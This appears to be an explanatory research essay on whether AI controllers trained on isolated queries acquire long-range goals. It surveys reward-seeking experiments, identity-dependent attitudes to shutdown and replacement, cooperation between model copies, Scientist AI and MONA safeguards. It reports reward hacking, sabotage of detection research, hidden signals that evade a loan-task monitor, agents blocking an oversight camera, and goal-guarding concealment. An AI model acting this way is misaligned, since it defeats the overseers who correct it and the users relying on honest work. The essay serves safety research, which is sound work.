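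Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-range goal because such a goal leads to goal-guarding. A model's curiosity might sometimes lose it reward. If that curiosity extended over years, the model might start seeking reward to avoid modification, and so score higher. But gradient descent moves in tiny steps that each have to improve the reward, and a slightly longer horizon may not improve it. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the synapses of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family to make them devoted to the distant future. This seems unlikely to work, but Carlsmith doesn't rule it out because people have poor intuitions about which changes are possible in networks with so many parameters.

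### A budget classifier and a language model

The argument is weak for a small budget classifier. The one that Zhai and colleagues trained takes 16 features of a question and chooses one of five budgets. Those features include nothing about later queries or the user's reactions, and the classifier could learn its labels without representing either. It is hard to see why its goal would be "correct answers over all time" rather than "the right label for this question", and it may not have a goal at all.

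The premise about equal reward holds for the classifier, but it has little consequence. A classifier with a goal that extended to later queries would have to reproduce the same labels in training. To behave differently after deployment, it would also need to detect that its choices had begun to affect later queries, and its 16 features don't contain that information. Training has nothing to remove in this case. The classifier can still affect later queries, for instance if its low budgets on hard questions lead users to bring only easy ones, but it doesn't choose those budgets for that effect.

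A large language model that controls its own reasoning is a more serious candidate for having goals that extend beyond the training episode. It has learned from text about people who plan for decades, and it can represent a user, a next session and other copies of itself. When developers train it on separate questions, a long-range goal earns the same reward as a short-range one unless the model wastes tokens on it. Whether training removes the goal depends on the penalties for wasted tokens and whether any training tasks require a choice between immediate and later reward.

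MetaCtrl falls between the two. Its controller is a language model, so it might be able to represent a long-range goal, but it can only give a few fixed instructions to the model that writes the answers. It cannot leave a note or suggest an easier follow-up question, so it could influence later queries only by making the current answer better, worse, longer or shorter. Narrow outputs therefore limit how a controller can pursue a long-range goal, even if they don't prevent it from having one, but they don't limit the model that writes the answers in this way.

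### Reward for this episode or for every copy

Training might lead a model to pursue reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. For example, one copy learns that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite, while the other learns the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use that style shows how far the model follows the grader.

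In a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, this difference tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The experiment does not show whether the model sought a high score for its own sake or as a means to something later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of follow-up questions from the same project, states that current models probably seek the grader's approval for its own sake. It proposes testing this by changing what a model believes about the graders' power over its long-term goals, because that power should matter to a model that seeks approval only as a means.

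A model might seek reward only for the current episode, or for every instance (running copy) that shares its weights. In a March 2026 online analysis, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research and a co-author discussed which is more likely. They argue that models may start with the wider scope because people usually write about an AI as one individual with one name, and developers train a consistent character into all its instances. If a model takes "I" to mean its weights, it would count rewards in other episodes as its own.

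They expect training to work against a goal that extends beyond one episode when episodes interact. For example, some developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode with its own reward, how it completed an earlier task. A model that cares about reward in all episodes might hide a trick it used so that developers don't block that trick in future, but hiding it would lower the reward for the confession. Or if several instances work on one codebase and each is scored on its own part, an instance loses reward if it neglects its part to help another. Training then either narrows the model's goal or teaches the model to hide the wider one. If episodes never interact, the wider goal may survive without being hidden.

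Mallen and a co-author consider three types of reward-seeker that might appear in the near future and think the most likely is the one that cares only about the current episode.

| What the model seeks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Reward beyond the episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |

These figures are tentative judgements and assume that the model is one of these three types, so they don't show how likely a model is to seek reward at all. The two researchers favour the narrow scope mainly because they doubt that near-future models will be good at goal-guarding, believe a model's sense of self is easy to change, and expect some interaction between training episodes. By their argument, a controller trained only on isolated queries would face less pressure towards the narrow scope.

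Alex Meinke, who also worked on the reward-seeking experiments, argues that some common training methods widen the scope of an agent's goals. An agent may hand parts of a task to copies of itself, or continue after software has replaced its full history with a summary. In both cases it does better if it treats the other instances as working towards its own goal. Meinke expects current training to include much more of this than of competition between agents. When one reward covers the whole task, all these instances belong to the same episode, so their cooperation is not unusual. An agent would go beyond what was rewarded if it also treated an instance helping a different user as working towards its goal.

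Meinke also cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards sabotaged research into detecting such behaviour, partly so that future instances could get reward easily. This resembles investment across episodes, but the researchers had designed that model's training to produce reward hacking, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the behaviour arises in ordinary training.

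Developers can change what a model means by "I" quite easily, according to an experiment by Hao and Ho (2026) in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues each, filtered to exclude any preferences or intentions. One version identified with its weights, another with the single running instance, and others with their model family, goal or preferences. Hao and Ho then asked each version whether it would approve changes such as shutting it down and giving its work to a substitute. The table shows the percentage of responses that approved.

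| Proposal | Original models | Identify with weights | Identify with instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with an identical copy | 47 | 74 | 11 |
| Replace it with an unrelated model | 58 | 18 | 5 |
| Make an extra copy that brings no task benefit | 15 | 53 | 24 |

In Hao and Ho's hypothetical scenarios, a model that identified with its weights was much more willing to give up the current instance if a copy continued. This supports the claim that a model's sense of self affects how it values other instances. But the model had no reward to lose and no tokens to allocate in these scenarios, so the results don't show that it would put less effort into one query to help a copy with another.

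A long-range goal could also appear after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that such a goal might need to arise only once, perhaps by chance or because someone gave an instance an especially ambitious task. It could then spread to other instances through stored memory, shared context or further training during deployment. So even a controller whose training kept every query separate could pick up a long-range goal from another instance's notes.

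### Imitating far-sighted people

Language models first learn to predict human writing, and people often accept a worse result now for a better one later. A model that imitates a company founder may therefore produce plans that span years, even though training never rewarded it for how those plans turned out. Forum discussions of myopia list this kind of imitation as one way a system trained on short episodes could still act for the long term.

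The idea fits *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If that character is a conscientious colleague, it might leave notes for the next person because such colleagues do. In its summary of this work, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account explains an important part of assistants' behaviour, but leaves open whether later training also gives them goals of their own.

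An inference controller could learn to do work that helps with later queries by copying people who plan ahead, without aiming to raise its own future scores. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post about agents that ignore later rewards, describes an ideal imitator that aims only to make its current imitation accurate. It would never give a human a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate later, but it would spend an hour organising files for next week if the person it imitates would do so. Later training that penalises token use and scores each query alone would tend to weaken the controller's habit of working ahead in the situations that training covers.

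### Cooperation between copies

An agent that cares only about its own episode can still act in ways that benefit later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives the agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. An agent that ignores the next episode should press it. But the agent may expect that its predecessor, which reasons the same way, made the same choice. If both press, the current agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 points, and if both refrain, it gets 0. It may therefore refrain, even though its choice cannot change what its predecessor did.

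If q is the probability that the predecessor made the same choice, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10q and refraining has an expected value of −10(1 − q). Refraining is better when q is above 0.55. This calculation uses the agent's own choice as evidence about its predecessor's, as in evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, which considers only the effects of a choice, the agent should press the button whatever q is.

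An agent's uncertainty about which step it is on can have a similar effect. Suppose the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it comes after the thousandth step, it should not press the button, to protect its own score. A controller that cannot tell whether it is handling an early or a late query could likewise have a selfish reason to treat later queries well.

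Policy-gradient training should discourage this kind of cooperation, because within any episode pressing the button always earns 1 point more than refraining. A comment on the post makes this point too, but adds that selection among whole policies might encourage cooperation, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Training doesn't directly correct the agent's reasoning about copies, however, if it never includes a situation like the button game.

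Instances of one model resemble each other to some extent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that what one instance reported or decided usually helped predict what another would, even when the two had reasoned differently. When instances shared intermediate reasoning, that text typically accounted for about half the variation in their outputs. Two copies that answer different users' questions may therefore make different choices.

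*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to such similarity. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

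GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation by their own expected score and seldom mentioned the total for both players. The agent in the button game likewise refrains for its own benefit.

Kundu and colleagues formalise this reasoning by supposing that when one player changes its strategy, a similar player makes the same change with probability b. In the earlier note example, an instance that starts writing notes loses 0.06 on its own query and gains 0.10 if the instance before it also starts writing them. Its expected gain is 0.10b − 0.06, which is positive when b is above 0.6. An instance that reasoned this way could write notes that help other queries even if its objective covered only its own.

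The experiments don't show that models do this when they answer ordinary queries. The prompts described the game and stated the similarity. A controller normally gets no such information, and most of the models defected without it. Some models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. A careful estimate of the correlation therefore cannot explain all the cooperation. Kundu and colleagues varied how much reasoning effort some models used before choosing, but they did not test whether a model would give up any of that effort to help a copy.

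## Designs and tests that keep queries separate

A controller that would do worse on one query to do better on another can succeed only if its handling of the first affects the second. Developers can remove many of these links between queries, though doing so usually reduces performance or convenience.

### Cutting the links one at a time

An operator can fix the penalty per unit of compute instead of letting it adjust to recent use. The controller then cannot lower the penalty on later queries by using less compute on this one, even if an outer loop would reward it for doing so. But compute use drifts from the budget when harder queries arrive, and someone has to choose a new penalty. If that person considers how many users came back last month when choosing it, deployment results influence the controller again. A fixed penalty also does not prevent short, low-compute answers that steer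 the user.

Hiding the remaining balance prevents the controller from rationing a shared pool according to what is left. In the earlier example with five units and two queries, the best controller that sees the balance averages 1.435 correct answers. A controller that sees only a price averages 1.425 if the price is 0.20 per unit. At 0.05 it averages 1.375, because it uses four units on the first query and leaves one for the second. The loss can be small, but only if the price suits the pool. A language model might still infer the balance from the number of earlier questions in its context. Hiding the balance matters less for safety than the other measures, because rationing gives a controller no reason to influence which queries come next.

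Clearing memory between queries stops notes and conversation history from reaching the next query, but also loses the benefits of memory. Even then, the user remembers the last answer and a code repository keeps the last edit, so a controller without memory can still affect the queries it receives later.

With a fixed training set, the controller's answers cannot change the questions it trains on. But the controller also stops learning from the people it serves, and may become less accurate as their questions change. A fixed set can still contain the effects of earlier answers. In the example of suggested follow-up questions, suggestions looked helpful in the logs but lowered each answer's score. And if developers score whole conversations in a fixed set, an early answer can still get credit for how well a later one scores.

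Finally, developers can decline to select versions based on their results after release. This removes the outer loop that taught Krueger and colleagues' learners to cooperate, and unlike context swapping, it doesn't need interchangeable environments. But developers lose a way to find faults that fixed tests miss. A strict ban would also prevent them from withdrawing a harmful model, although a single withdrawal exerts very little selection pressure.

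These measures limit what a controller can affect and what training rewards. They do not remove a long-range goal that the controller already has.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

The Scientist AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* combines the last three safeguards. Bengio and colleagues want its Predictor to estimate how probable a statement is without favouring any outcome that the estimate might bring about. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions (the prior) and a fixed dataset.

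Before training, a separate process marks each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as a claim somebody made. "The Earth is flat" is then recorded as something a named source wrote. The Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true, and training does not reward it for repeating the claim. Bengio and colleagues hope this will also keep the Predictor from adopting the aims of the people whose writing it learns from.

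The Predictor is stateless, so it keeps no writable memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an extra precaution. Statelessness does not fully isolate queries, because the surrounding software, which they call the Scaffold, controls what carries over and can put a history of earlier queries into the context of a new one.

The main precaution is consequence-invariant training. The objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint must not reward a Predictor for what its answers cause, or for what anyone predicts or wants them to cause. Developers may compare checkpoints using the fixed dataset, but may not pick the one with the lowest error after deployment, because a system can reduce that error by making the world easier to predict. The news recommender, for example, could make its audience more predictable. The ban on rewarding predicted consequences also rules out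 a reward based on a forecast of whether the user will return, which Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode does not count.

Records of what happened after deployment can enter the dataset for a later training run. The next Predictor then learns from events that the previous one influenced, but training doesn't reward either Predictor for that influence.

A Predictor must still account for the effects of its answers, because a published forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure. Training therefore includes questions about how probable an event would be if the system released a particular answer. The Scaffold searches for an answer that stays accurate after release. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to these hypothetical questions.

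Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Their definition requires training to treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, for any relabelling of future outcomes that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast shifts the odds. If a Predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down pushes the number up when it is at −3, it must push the number down equally hard at 3. It therefore cannot steer the number to 5 from both places, which would require an upward push at 3 as well. It could still steer the number to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

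The mathematical requirement applies to the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards harmful effects could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The Scaffold therefore includes a check called the Guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding the answer. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the Guardrail would still raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit. They prove that, at every step of training,

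P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group Predictors with similar training error into bands, and both factors refer to these bands. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

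The proof takes only a few lines, and its conclusion depends on whether both factors are small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require errors that fit together across many queries. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful turns with each, and the Guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

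The calculation is fragile because one network answers every query with the same weights. A Predictor that consistently underestimates slow emotional harm could misjudge nearly all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors had that flaw, the dangerous share would be close to 1%, even though none of them aimed at the harm. Bengio and colleagues recognise a technical version of this problem. Their estimate of rarity weakens if many Predictors in a band share the same kind of harmful error because it adds little to training error.

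The case for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous. But C_bad could be large if danger happens to correlate with something that affects training, such as gradient size. Researchers could check whether such features predict danger among Predictors with similar training error. To test R_shell, they could train many Predictors and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none would not prove it.

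The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to produce a particular effect, and that a perfect Predictor would be safe behind the Guardrail. The second assumption could fail if many releases, each with an acceptable risk, together carried an unacceptable risk. One possible remedy is a risk budget that each release reduces. Queries would then share a pool again, but it would be a pool of permitted risk instead of compute, and the Scaffold would manage it. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

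The guarantee does not cover misuse, hostile instructions hidden in a query, or mistakes caused by too little data or compute. It also does not cover agents built on the Predictor or groups of interacting Predictors. The argument is theoretical, and it gives the requirements for the process that marks facts and claims but not how that process works.

### A learned controller inside the design

The Explainer is the component most like an inference controller. It proposes the intermediate statements that the Predictor averages over. Bengio and colleagues explain how these statements help train the Predictor, but they do not give a separate objective for training the Explainer. They also do not penalise its use of compute or give a rule for when it should stop proposing sets of statements.

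Their conditions for using tools, such as a database search, come closer to what a controller would need. A tool call must reduce error on the current query. Developers should judge any learned component that chooses tool calls by whether it lowers training error, never by its effects on the world. They could train a controller the same way, by rewarding it for reducing the Predictor's error on each question in a fixed set, subtracting a penalty for compute at a fixed rate, and choosing its checkpoint on held-out questions. Zhai and colleagues' budget classifier is already close to this, because it learned from fixed questions with a fixed penalty rate.

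Such a controller could satisfy the ban on rewarding consequences, but it would not meet the requirement that the Predictor's training error reach its minimum only at the exact posterior. A controller penalised for compute does best by stopping early whenever removing the remaining error would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error. Developers would therefore have to keep the compute penalty out of the Predictor's objective.

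The controller would also need enough safety questions in its training set, as Bengio and colleagues require for the Predictor. A controller that cannot recognise rare queries gives them the budget that suits common ones, and the Guardrail's questions about harm might be rare.

Fornasiere and colleagues set a lower standard for the component that generates reasoning, which seems too lenient for a controller that chooses what the Predictor considers. If the Predictor were fully coherent, this choice would not affect the answer, because averaging over whether any statement is true or false would always give the same result. Real networks are not fully coherent, which is partly why intermediate statements can improve their answers.

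Suppose the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two statements, A and B. It estimates the probability of harm as 0.06 if A is true and 0.02 if A is false, which averages 0.04. For B, the estimates are 0.03 and 0.01, which average 0.02. If the Scaffold withholds answers with a harm probability above 0.03, it will withhold the answer if the controller chooses A and release it if the controller chooses B. The controller can thus change the decision without stating a probability.

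The formal argument covers this case because Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor's output to include any averaging over the Explainer's statements. A learned controller that affects this averaging should therefore also be stateless and have consequence-invariant training. The controller described above could plausibly meet both requirements, but one trained on user ratings or a session's total reward would not.

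### Objections to Scientist AI

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay that appears to address the 2025 proposal, objects that a system without goals can still give dangerous answers. If a user asks how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that involves building an AI agent. Consequence-invariant training does not prevent this, because a dangerous plan can be an accurate answer. The 2026 design relies on the Guardrail to withhold such answers.

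The essay also argues that a system must act to learn what causes what, because observations alone often fit several causal explanations. One commenter replied that some causal knowledge is easy to obtain, since causes generally come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The essay's author answered that such a system would only index what people already know. In the 2026 design, the data can include the results of other people's experiments, and the Scaffold can gather more information under explicit rules. But choosing an experiment means working now to help with later answers, so the Scaffold would have to make the investments that the Predictor avoids.

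Another forum critic worried that selecting for accuracy could itself produce a deceptive agent inside the network. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. They admit that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an earlier talk by Bengio (2025), makes the more limited claim that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

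According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, critics also question whether the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and whether it will arrive in time to matter. Bengio believes it need not cost more than current methods and that developers could build it in stages.

### Approval in place of results

An agent that carries out long tasks has to prepare for later steps, so its developers cannot simply stop rewarding preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding an action for how useful it looks in advance instead of for what follows from it. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An action a in situation s earns

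r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards earn the action no further credit.

Writing the note lowers this query's value by 0.06 and raises the next one's by 0.10. An overseer who expects that benefit adds 0.10 in approval, for a net gain of 0.04. If the overseer sees no use for the note, training discourages it, even if it would have helped. The agent can still learn to give up value on one query to help a later one, but only in ways that the overseer understands and approves of.

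Farquhar and colleagues developed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward for behaviour the designers don't want. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for tests that were valid and correct, even if they were easy to pass. Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward and wrote better code.

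In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality. Changing the nationality on the forms made the ordinarily trained model's decisions much less accurate but hardly affected the MONA model's.

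The third task was a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could push both into the hole. The MONA agent didn't block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but some planning lengths still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

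These tasks were simple and designed to elicit the problem, so they don't show how often it arises elsewhere. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as writing code that just returns the expected test outputs. It can also prevent useful discoveries. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, and intend it for future ones whose plans people cannot evaluate.

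### How approval can bring long-range aims back

In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that this kind of training offers little protection. If A(s, a) now stands for the agent's entire score for an action, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal over the long run:

R = A(s, a) − γ·max A(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ is the discount factor. An agent that maximises A one step at a time chooses the same actions as an agent that maximises the long-run total of R. If approval accurately reflects long-term results, the agent has to predict those results to earn approval, so it may learn the same long-range planning as an agent rewarded for the results themselves.

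Ngo also argued that the overseer could be manipulated. Suppose an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book and is swayed by the propaganda in that prediction. The overseer then approves of the paragraph, which reinforces the system's plan. An overseer who cannot predict the book in such detail may be safe from manipulation, but may also be unable to train the system to write good novels.

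Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that training on one step at a time need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead, but argued that small errors in approval are less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in an ordinary reward. For example, an overseer who saw an agent trying to seize power to collect berries would disapprove, even if the plan would yield more berries. Shah also expected AI systems to help overseers stay ahead of the agents they train.

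One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments supports part of Ngo's argument. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of giving each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision. The hidden signals returned because a tone that influenced the copy now received approval. In the main experiments, approval did not depend on such results and the hidden signals did not appear. However, the programming and loan tasks had only two steps, and in the longer grid world the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, so none of the three tests Ngo's claim about long and difficult plans.

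The overseer of an inference controller should judge whether a suggested follow-up question would help the user. An overseer who instead scores suggestions by the expected accuracy of the next answer will favour those that steer users to easy questions. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with using a prediction market as the overseer in the loan task. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward and so encourage the signal.

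### A two-query test

Developers could test whether a controller invests by giving it pairs of questions and offering an extra action on the first, such as writing a note that uses up some of its reasoning budget. For example, the action might lower the chance of a correct answer to the first question by 0.05. If the link between the questions is open, the note is available on the second question and raises the chance of a correct answer there by 0.20. If the link is cut, the software deletes the note. Developers truthfully state in the instructions which condition applies. The action therefore adds 0.15 expected correct answers per pair when the link is open and loses 0.05 when it is cut.

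The developers train two copies of the same model, one with the link open and one with it cut, and score every question separately. Both copies should take the action less often as training proceeds, because it affects the first question's score only by lowering it by 0.05. If the action becomes more frequent only in the copy with the open link, some credit is probably passing from the second question to the first. The developers could then look for the cause by removing possible channels one at a time, starting with any selection among checkpoints.

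After training, they test both copies with the link open and with the link cut. With 500 pairs in each condition, the margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% is about 6 percentage points. The table shows what the main patterns of results would suggest.

| Copy trained with open link | Copy trained with cut link | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely takes the action | Rarely takes the action | No sign of investment |
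| Takes it only when the link is open | Rarely takes it | Training with the open link taught investment |
| Takes it whether the link is open or cut | Rarely takes it | Training with the open link taught a habit |
| Takes it only when the link is open | Takes it only when the link is open | Investment came from the starting model or from a goal that generalised |
| Takes it whether the link is open or cut | Takes it whether the link is open or cut | The action has some other appeal, or is a habit from earlier training |

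If both copies take the action only when the link is open, the developers should run the same test on the starting model. If the starting model already behaved this way, it may have learned to imitate people who plan ahead. If the behaviour appeared only during training, the controller is more likely to have a goal that extends beyond the query. The developers could also reduce the benefit from 0.20 to 0.02, which should make a controller that weighs the results stop taking the action.

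If the controller never invests, the result is harder to interpret. It may not have learned that the action helps, so the developers should train a third copy on the combined score for both questions. If that copy doesn't learn to take the action when the link is open, the test is too difficult to be informative. Training may also have taught the first two copies not to write notes, while leaving unchanged how they value later queries. Offering the same trade in an unfamiliar form would help detect this, but the test still could not rule out goal-guarding.

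A second version should let the action change which question comes next. Instead of saving a note, the controller would suggest a follow-up that leads the user to an easier question, with the same loss of 0.05 and gain of 0.20. A controller that writes notes but doesn't make these suggestions is taking the loss to save information, but not to steer its users.
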